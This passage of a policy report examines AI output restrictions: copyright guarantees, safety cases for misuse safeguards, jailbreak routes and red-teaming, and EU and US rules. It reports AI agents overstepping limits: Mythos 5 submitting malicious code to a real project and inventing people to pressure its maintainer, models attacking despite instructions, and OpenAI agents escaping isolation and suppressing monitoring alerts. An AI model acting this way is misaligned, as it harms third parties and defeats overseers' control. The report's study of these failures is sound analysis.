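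Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that such definitions are both too strict and too lenient. They are too strict because they restrict a model's use of facts, ideas and out-of-copyright works, which anyone may copy, and take no account of fair use. They are too lenient when many documents contain the same protected expression. Cohen agrees with these criticisms but does not think they make mathematical guarantees pointless. A condition that is too strict can still be enough to prevent infringement, but one that is too lenient cannot. Vyas and colleagues had left open whether courts would accept their approach.

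Cohen's alternative is based on the "clean room", a procedure companies use to make a compatible product without copying a competitor's. Engineers receive a description of what the product does but never see the original, so any similarity must come from independent work. Cohen imagines a user working with a model trained without a particular book or anything derived from it. If she would be very unlikely to copy the book in that setting, he calls her blameless. The guarantee is that a blameless user is also unlikely to copy anything when she uses the real model, whatever she does with it, including asking many questions and combining the answers.

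He proves that differentially private training can provide this guarantee. Such training limits how much any one item in the data can change the finished model. The limit applies to the model, not to each answer, so asking more questions does not weaken it. The training data must also be "golden", which means that no two items contain expression from the same copyrighted work.

The numbers are demanding. Leaving out a small extra term, the risk of copying is at most about

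e^ε × N × β,

where ε is the privacy setting (a lower value is stricter), N is the number of copyrighted works in the data, and β is the user's chance of copying in the clean room. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the multiplier is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a one in ten risk would need a β of about three in a billion. Cohen gives one in a million for this example, but that does not follow from his formula. He guesses that a conscientious user could achieve something between one in a million and one in a billion, so even the toast would be close to the limit. The formula is probably too pessimistic, because it treats every work in the data as an equal risk whatever the user is writing.

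Cohen calls it "hopeless" to assemble a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch. He considers a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items feasible but expensive, and one that size might be enough to fine-tune an existing model. Nobody can check whether a user is blameless, not even the user. For cases where copying happens anyway, he proposes that the developer should pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, because experts could check that by examining the data.

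## How do developers build safety claims on output restrictions?

Nobody can prove that a filter on dangerous answers is secure, so a developer that wants to release a powerful model has to use evidence to argue that the risk is low enough. This argument is called a safety case.

### Two arguments for releasing a model

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model is too weak to give anyone serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack. In a *control* case, the developer accepts that the model could give such help and argues that safeguards keep people from getting it.

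In an inability case, developers argue that a model is not capable of causing a given harm, and they use tests of what the model can do as evidence. If the argument is sound, it still holds after someone jailbreaks the model or steals its weights. In a control case, developers argue that the model is safe as long as the restrictions on it work.

Developers based safety claims on their models' lack of dangerous capabilities for as long as they could. Anthropic's policy is to add protections once a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below this threshold. Three months later, it could not make the same judgment about Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established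 that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests.

An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, can fail before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 while it was still trying to find out whether the model needed them, and it says that evaluations take longer as models approach the threshold for requiring such safeguards.

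OpenAI was in a similar position early in 2025, when it said that its models were "on the cusp" of crossing its own high-risk threshold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) quotes this statement as a sign that safe deployment would soon depend on safeguards.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy required the new safeguards to make Opus 4 "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its weapons-related abilities. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as requiring the company to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get such a weapon and to put significant obstacles in the way. The company set no numerical limit on risk because it thought nobody could estimate the risk confidently.

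The argument assumes that a would-be attacker with little expertise needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The safeguards are not meant to block single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic then considers how an attacker might get sustained help and argues that each way is unlikely to work.

| How the attacker gets help | Why Anthropic considers it unlikely |
|---|---|
| Uses a universal jailbreak that is public | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic expects to notice and repair them quickly |
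| Finds a universal jailbreak alone | The attacker would have to find it well before paid testers and hobbyists do |
| Buys a secret jailbreak | The seller would have to hide it from Anthropic, and the purchase itself could expose the buyer |
| Abuses a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers | Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and watches for leaked access keys |
| Steals the weights or uses a stolen copy | Security controls would stop most thieves, and Anthropic would act against a public copy |
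| Asks questions that look harmless | Anthropic designed the classifiers to block this |

The last reason is the weakest because it describes what the classifiers are meant to do without giving evidence that they do it. Glukhov and colleagues had already shown why checking answers one at a time cannot fully prevent someone from assembling harmful instructions from harmless parts.

Anthropic considers a public jailbreak the most important threat. It expected a highly effective one to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often, which could mean 6 to 12 days of access during a 60-day weapons project. The gaps would seriously hinder an attacker who runs into a new problem every few days, but would barely affect one who could ask all their questions in a single day. Anthropic says it is unsure whether a short burst of help would be enough, and it "provisionally excluded" this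 possibility from its main analysis. If that exclusion is wrong, the whole case is much weaker.

The test evidence also came from a somewhat different system. In the public challenge of February 2025, the four people who got answers to every question each needed at least 33 hours, by Anthropic's estimate. But they were attacking larger classifiers that guarded against chemical weapons. The classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller, aimed to refuse fewer harmless requests and at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic points out most of these differences and says the deployed system might be less robust. In newer tests of the classifiers it was about to release, it found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which it said it could fix.

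### From hours of testing to expected harm

A developer still has to decide whether thirty-three hours is enough. Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, show how a hypothetical developer could use numbers to decide. They follow a five-step plan from the Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and then argues that all of this is sufficient.

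The imaginary developer begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. In this case, the threat is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts choose one way the novice could cause that harm and write requests that the novice would probably make.

A red team, a group paid to break the safeguards, then tries to get those requests answered. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests the tester had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

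Account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

Developers next use the testers' effort to estimate how many people the safeguards would deter. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant would need 100 answers and ask five questions a day, which takes 20 days. If the red team's results suggest that getting 100 answers past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice now needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. Experts estimate how long people would keep trying. If half of them would persist for 20 days but only one in 25 for 60 days, the safeguards prevent most attempts even though they can be broken.

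Clymer and colleagues then calculate the harm that the assistant adds in a year:

added harm = *a* × *D* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *a* is the number of attempts in a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The chance that an attempt succeeds is *p*₁ with the protected assistant and *p*₀ with no assistant, each averaged over the different lengths of time people would spend on an attempt. The developer releases the assistant only if the added harm is below a threshold it chose in advance.

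The red team keeps searching for jailbreaks after release, when far more people can look for weaknesses. Its search includes social media and black markets. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing and making the safeguards useless. With their example figures, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer with different figures could get a very different result, and the researchers call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

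### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year want to use an AI assistant to cause a particular disaster, each success would do equal damage, and the developer will accept at most 0.05 extra successes a year, or one every 20 years.

| Situation | Share who can bear the effort | Chance that each of them succeeds | Expected successes per year | Increase due to the assistant |
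|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2% | 0.5% | 0.01 | None |
| Assistant with working safeguards | 4% | 1% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 50% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |

With working safeguards, four people persist and each has a 1% chance, so the expected number of successes is 0.04. Subtracting the 0.01 that would have happened anyway leaves 0.03, which is within the limit.

If someone posts a universal jailbreak online, everyone can immediately get past the safeguards without effort. The situation then returns to the one in the last row of the table, and the added risk rises to 0.49, nearly ten times the limit.

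Fast repair can bring the yearly figure back down. If each day of exposure adds a day's share of the extra risk, then

added successes per year = 0.03 + 0.46 × (days exposed ÷ 365).

A jailbreak that works for a week raises the total to about 0.039, which is within the limit, but one that works for 30 days raises it to about 0.068, which is over the limit. This developer can tolerate a working jailbreak for just under 16 days a year at most.

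The formula assumes that the help stops when the developer fixes the weakness. But a person who saved 100 answers on the first day would still have them after the fix, so a short exposure could be worse than the formula suggests. A well-publicised jailbreak might also tempt more people to try, but the simulation by Clymer and colleagues assumes that the number of attempts stays the same.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

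The calculation is reassuring only if the red team is at least as good at breaking safeguards as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring testers who have successfully jailbroken systems before and paying them bonuses for breaking this one. Testers should not own shares in the company, because shareholders could lose money if a release is delayed. They should also know at least as much about the safeguards as a real attacker would. These rules are sensible, and letting testers pick the easiest requests first makes the test even stricter.

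A small team of testers can still miss jailbreaks that a large public finds. Cunningham and colleagues reported that outside experts found universal jailbreaks that paid testers had missed in one Anthropic design. In the invented example, the claim fails if 8% of people get past the safeguards instead of 4%, because the added risk becomes 0.07. Probably no one can estimate people's persistence accurately enough to support a safety case with so little margin.

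The safety case also assumes that a model behaves in testing as it will with the public. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That argument is much weaker now. In a 2026 study of how models behaved in simulated cyberattacks, AI Security Institute researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of some results because it recognised the simulation too often. This problem matters more for refusals, which depend on the model's own behaviour, than for a separate classifier.

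The risk model treats each attempt as independent, but a shared jailbreak helps many people at the same time. An average of 0.04 disasters a year could mean a 4% chance of one disaster or a 0.4% chance of ten in the same year. The formula gives both cases the same score, but a government planning its hospitals would treat them differently, so a developer should report the worst plausible year as well as the average.

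Clymer and colleagues do not say how much risk is acceptable, and their imaginary developer sets its own limit. Anthropic likewise wrote the standard for Opus 4, chose among several possible readings of it, and judged that it had complied. It acknowledges that a stricter reading would have required more. According to AI News, the company has also said that it still has difficulty telling when a model crosses its thresholds.

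Outsiders can check such judgements only if they get access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model without giving it to the Institute for testing, the first time the company had bypassed the Institute.

The method suits harmful projects that need many answers over a long time. Clymer and colleagues say that it is hard to justify when a few answers could do serious damage, and they leave open how to handle threats that develop too quickly for a fix. Some cyberattacks may be threats of this kind, so a developer cannot assume that a good argument about biological weapons also works for hacking.

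### A test with the restriction switched off

A control case does not cover what happens when the safeguards are off. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute tested seven AI models on a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times. To find out the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers.

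UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

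The Institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They found no resulting harm. But the Institute says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people paying attention, not on a technical barrier.

The classifiers were off in this test, so they did not fail. UK AISI also stresses that the public cannot buy the models in the form it tested. A developer could therefore correctly say that the incident does not disprove its claim about the public product. But the incident does show that this claim leaves out a lot about how the models behave without classifiers.

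The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a promise that the safeguards will stay in place. Part of the evidence is that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove them. In July, testers rather than outsiders switched off the classifiers, with permission and as part of their job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls this standard practice for cybersecurity evaluations. It describes four other incidents in which Claude models without these safeguards broke into real systems after a configuration mistake connected a supposedly offline test to the internet.

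iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the organisations Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 for defensive security work also use it without Fable 5's classifiers. A safety case for Fable 5 does not cover these organisations' use of Mythos 5, so Anthropic needs a separate argument based on whom it invites and how they use the model.

The July test also involved no malicious user. Clymer and colleagues assume that an assistant could plausibly cause the relevant disaster only by helping someone who wants it. That was reasonable for chatbots and weapons in 2025, but it is a poor assumption about an agent that can open accounts, write to strangers and submit code while pursuing an ordinary task.

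The Institute later investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it generally said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

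These results suggest that a model's training may not be a dependable substitute for the classifiers when they are off. Järviniemi and colleagues also kept the classifiers off, so the results do not show how well the classifiers would have worked. Repeating the scenario with the classifiers on would test the developers' claim most directly.

### How developers reply

Developers answer many of these objections by pointing out that they rely on several safeguards. Anthropic trained Opus 4 to refuse dangerous requests, put classifiers around it, and used slower but more accurate programs to review conversations afterwards. It also pays people who report jailbreaks and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

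Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each independently miss one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand gets through. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. There is some evidence of such shared failures. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The human maintainer in the July test was a much more independent layer, since he had no reason to believe the model's claims.

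The second reply is that developers can repair weaknesses quickly. In an experiment for the Opus 4 case, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them by date. After it trained a classifier on variations of the older attacks, the success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The repair also raised false refusals on one set of biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

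This is good evidence that Anthropic can block more attacks of familiar kinds. But both halves of the data came from the same red-teaming exercise, and Anthropic says a new kind of attack might take weeks or months to fix. A developer also has to learn of a jailbreak before fixing it. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a report, based on 50 hours of a skilled tester's work at $520 an hour. That gives hobbyists a reason to report jailbreaks, but it would not persuade someone who wanted to build a weapon.

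Detection can be slow even inside a company. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's own evaluations happened in January 2026, but the company didn't identify it until August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic may have watched these test records less closely than public traffic, but a seven-month delay would be far too long for a safety case that allows one month.

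Finally, developers argue that society accepts some risk from every useful technology and that AI should not have to meet an impossible standard. Anthropic says that guarding against every conceivable path to harm, or promising safeguards that work 100% of the time, would not be worth it. Clymer and colleagues similarly warn that an evaluation that always assumes the worst could burden companies with false alarms.

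The principle is sound, but it is hard to compare the risks of AI with those of other technologies. An airline can check its risk estimates against decades of accident records. Anthropic says the risk of AI-assisted weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics", so it cannot show that this risk is as small as others that people accept.

The estimate of added harm also depends on the baseline. For Opus 4, Anthropic measured added harm against the tools that attackers had in 2023. When researchers bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in 2026, Anthropic compared what the bypass allowed with what other current models could do. The two cases concern different dangers, and each comparison may be reasonable for its purpose. But if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps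 growing. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, avoids this problem.

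## What do laws and regulators demand of output restrictions?

Companies have mostly set their own standards for output restrictions. The European Union, California and New York now have rules that affect how well a restriction must work, or what a company may say about it. None of these rules requires that a restriction never fail.

| Instrument | What it requires | Who has to show what | What can follow from failure |
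|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, copyright chapter | "Appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against infringing outputs | The developer shows the Commission how it complies | Action under the AI Act, and lawsuits from rights holders |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Safeguards robust enough under attack to keep the risk acceptable | The developer justifies the release in a report | Restriction or recall of the model; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
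| EU ban on "nudification" | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the images | The text does not say, but a provider needs evidence | Fines up to 7% of turnover or €35 million |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's published framework promises | The state proves a broken promise or a false statement | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from 2027 | The state, as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
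| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | Honest claims, and no serious interference with public rights | The state | Court orders, civil penalties and loss of profits |

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company may show compliance in other ways. Most large Western developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the chapter on safety.

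In the copyright chapter, signatories promise to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training text in an infringing way, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service. The chapter sets no acceptable failure rate and no test that a filter must pass.

An earlier draft of the Code called for "reasonable efforts" to keep a model from memorising so much that it repeatedly produced infringing outputs, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. Communia (2025), a group that campaigns for the public domain, notes that the final version has no such measure. A developer can therefore satisfy the Code with a good filter while song lyrics remain in the weights, although the Munich court in *GEMA* treated their presence there as an infringement in its own right. The Code would not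 protect the developer from that claim, and lawyers quoted in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* say that rights holders can still take action against companies that signed.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only the most capable models, those the AI Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. The developer also has to consider how it releases the model, because an output classifier does not protect an open-weight model.

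What counts as "sufficiently" robust depends on the level of risk the developer considers acceptable, much as in the safety cases that companies write for themselves. But the chapter limits this choice. Signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Before release, they must also send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies their decision, for example to rely on a classifier, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

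Signatories also recognise that they must keep checking whether their safeguards work. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, outlined a compliant framework that includes safety margins and a list of events that should trigger a new assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter a minimum standard of practice and suggests that it may shape what other countries expect.

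The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, examine models, order recalls, and fine developers that break the rules intentionally or negligently. Following the Code helps a company show that it complied, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory has obeyed the law.

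### Grok in early 2026

In the last days of December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to undress them. Grok publicly posted the edited pictures, which often showed the women in bikinis or transparent underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, and that around 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

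On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the pictures but did not change what subscribers could make with Grok. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using Grok's public account to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images for users in countries where they are illegal.

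Reuters reporters tested the new limits by giving the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asking for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often added that the person in the picture had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month, a fall small enough to be due to chance. Grok's public account had largely stopped producing such pictures by then, so X had evidently restricted the account but left the chatbot able to produce them.

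The reporters needed no jailbreak, and chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta all refused the same or very similar requests. This comparison is more damaging to xAI than the failure rate, because it shows that other companies had already blocked these requests.

Regulators responded under existing laws. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and on 16 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks. The Commission asked, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before it gave users these functions. Failing to do so can be a breach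 even if a later filter works perfectly.

### The EU ban on "nudification"

The EU then amended the AI Act to add a specific prohibition, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

Reasonable preventive measures can take a system outside the ban, but only if the provider did not design it to make the forbidden material. Under the final text, a provider may not put a system on the market in either of two cases:

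1. The system's intended purpose is to generate such material.
2. The system's design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

An app sold for undressing strangers in images falls under the first case no matter how many filters it has. A general image generator falls under the second only if both of its conditions are met. The regulation's recitals (introductory notes) add that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. EU lawmakers thus accepted a conditional claim for general image generators.

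The recitals list possible safeguards, including refusal training, output controls, content filters and abuse detection. They also mention cleaning the training data, which changes what the model learns. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This is slightly less strict than the article's own wording, "reliably prevent". Courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it, so a company would be unwise to rely on the softer phrase.

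AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, argued in April that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when somebody else jailbreaks their system. The legislators' final text adopts only part of this position. Providers must allow for foreseeable attempts to get round their safeguards and take reasonable steps when they learn of a successful one, but they do not have to anticipate attacks that need significant technical modification. Rewording a prompt clearly needs no technical modification, but training away an open-weight model's refusals may well count as a significant one, even if it costs little.

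The law makes a further allowance for open-weight developers, whose corrections only have to be reasonable given how they released the system. This is realistic for copies people have already downloaded, but it means the law requires the least correction where output restrictions are easiest to remove.

The article does not specify who must prove that safeguards were adequate. An authority that wants to fine a company would normally have to prove the violation, but the word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider without test results would be in a weak position. Testing safeguards against child sexual abuse material is legally awkward because the tester has to try to make illegal material. The recitals treat such testing as legitimate where national law provides a defence for it, so a provider's ability to prove that its filter works may depend on which country its testers are in.

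Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, expected it to cost most providers very little. She says in Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* that most of them do not want these images and already have measures in place. That seems right for the companies whose chatbots refused the Reuters requests, but their costs could still rise because a standard tied to the state of the art becomes stricter whenever somebody builds a better filter.

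Whether the ban would have applied to Grok's pictures depends largely on what they showed. The results were foreseeable and easy to reproduce, and a system that complies with two-thirds of such requests does not reliably prevent those results. But the ban covers only pictures that expose intimate parts or show explicit activity, and the recitals expressly exclude partial nudity that does neither. Many of the bikini pictures would therefore have fallen outside the ban, regardless of the quality of Grok's safeguards. The argument for excluding pictures with transparent clothing or exposed buttocks would have been much weaker.

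National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the ban. Individuals can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000.

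NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge enforcement. These sites exist to make such images, so nobody needs to assess their filters, and the difficulty is finding and stopping the operators. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services. It is also consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines on how the ban applies.

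### Published promises in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer decides which safeguards a model needs and how it checks that they are adequate, but the act sets no standard for filters.

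SB 53 turns a voluntary safety claim into a legal one. Suppose a company's framework says that it will not release a model with dangerous biological knowledge until paid testers have spent 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. If the company releases the model after 600 hours, it breaks the law, even if its classifier is excellent and nobody is harmed. Before SB 53, the company could have treated the 1,000 hours as a nonbinding target.

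A rival whose framework promises only to "consider suitable safeguards" would have much less to violate. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. They may also weaken a promise later if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Publication exposes a weak framework to criticism from researchers and customers, but SB 53 does not let the state reject a framework because its safeguards are too weak.

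SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that tests its system properly and announces that it found no universal jailbreak has not broken the law if someone else finds one the next day. The exception would not protect a developer whose own staff were working on a reported jailbreak when it made the announcement.

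The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition does not cover filters for song lyrics and nude images. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company subject to the framework duty, the maximum penalty for a violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit might deter it more than the penalty.

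New York almost adopted a stricter rule. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would have had to decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's SB 53. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish frameworks and make honest statements. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53.

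### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also challenge safety claims under general consumer law. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The case concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint alleges that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

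OpenAI had already acknowledged that models in a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The restriction at issue is therefore on an agent's actions during testing, not on ChatGPT's answers to the public. It was supposed to be working, unlike the classifiers that testers switched off in the AI Security Institute's exercise that month.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. He says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had told the public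 about only 27. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

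Pusateri's first point answers some of the claims better than others. If no laboratory can reliably contain its agents, it is harder to call OpenAI's precautions unusually poor. But a statement can be misleading even if every laboratory has the same problem, and the fact that the problem is shared might even support Bonta's view that the attack was foreseeable. The later improvements matter mostly to what a judge should order now, since they cannot show that the safeguards were adequate in July.

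The nuisance claim is harder to assess. California would have to show interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. That damage is limited, so the state's argument relies on what such agents could do to critical infrastructure.

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total would be at most about $265,000 if the court counted only the 53 or so incidents that OpenAI allegedly kept from the public, but could reach $5 billion if it counted one misleading statement to each of a million customers. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works.

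The complaint draws some of its evidence from OpenAI's own publications, including an October disclosure that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Disclosing failures can therefore help a plaintiff, but the alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27 suggests that not disclosing them is also a legal risk. Florida sued OpenAI before California did. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings.

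### The same limits under newer rules

Google's limits on snippets would probably meet the EU Code's copyright measure easily, since requiring "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards seems to call for a judgement much like the Second Circuit's. The plaintiffs' snippet test would also have been useful evidence for a regulator concerned about adversarial attacks. But the plaintiffs chose to run that test, whereas the Code's safety chapter requires developers to assess their safeguards against attack whether or not anyone sues.

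The nudification ban requires a lower failure rate than the court accepted. The snippet test yielded less than 16% of any book, and only in fragments. If an image generator failed on 16% of requests, each failure would produce a complete picture of a real person, and six or seven attempts would usually be enough to get one.

The court also judged Google's service as it stood at the time, whereas the EU's rules require companies to respond when people find new ways round a safeguard. Under a rule like California's, what matters is whether a company keeps its published promises. If Google had promised to show at most three snippets per search and its software had shown four, it would have broken that promise, even though its fair use defence would almost certainly have survived.

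## What can be done besides restricting outputs?

An output restriction works only while the developer, or a company it trusts, runs the model, so it has no effect on an open-weight model that people run themselves. Developers can instead change what a model learns, limit who may use it, or buy permission from the owners of the training material.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far it trailed the best closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general index of AI ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days before his calculation on 3 December, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model,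 Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Hacking skills seem to spread more slowly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for them, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and The Decoder reports that tests of Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, fit that pattern. Developers may have reached all these levels sooner with models they kept private.

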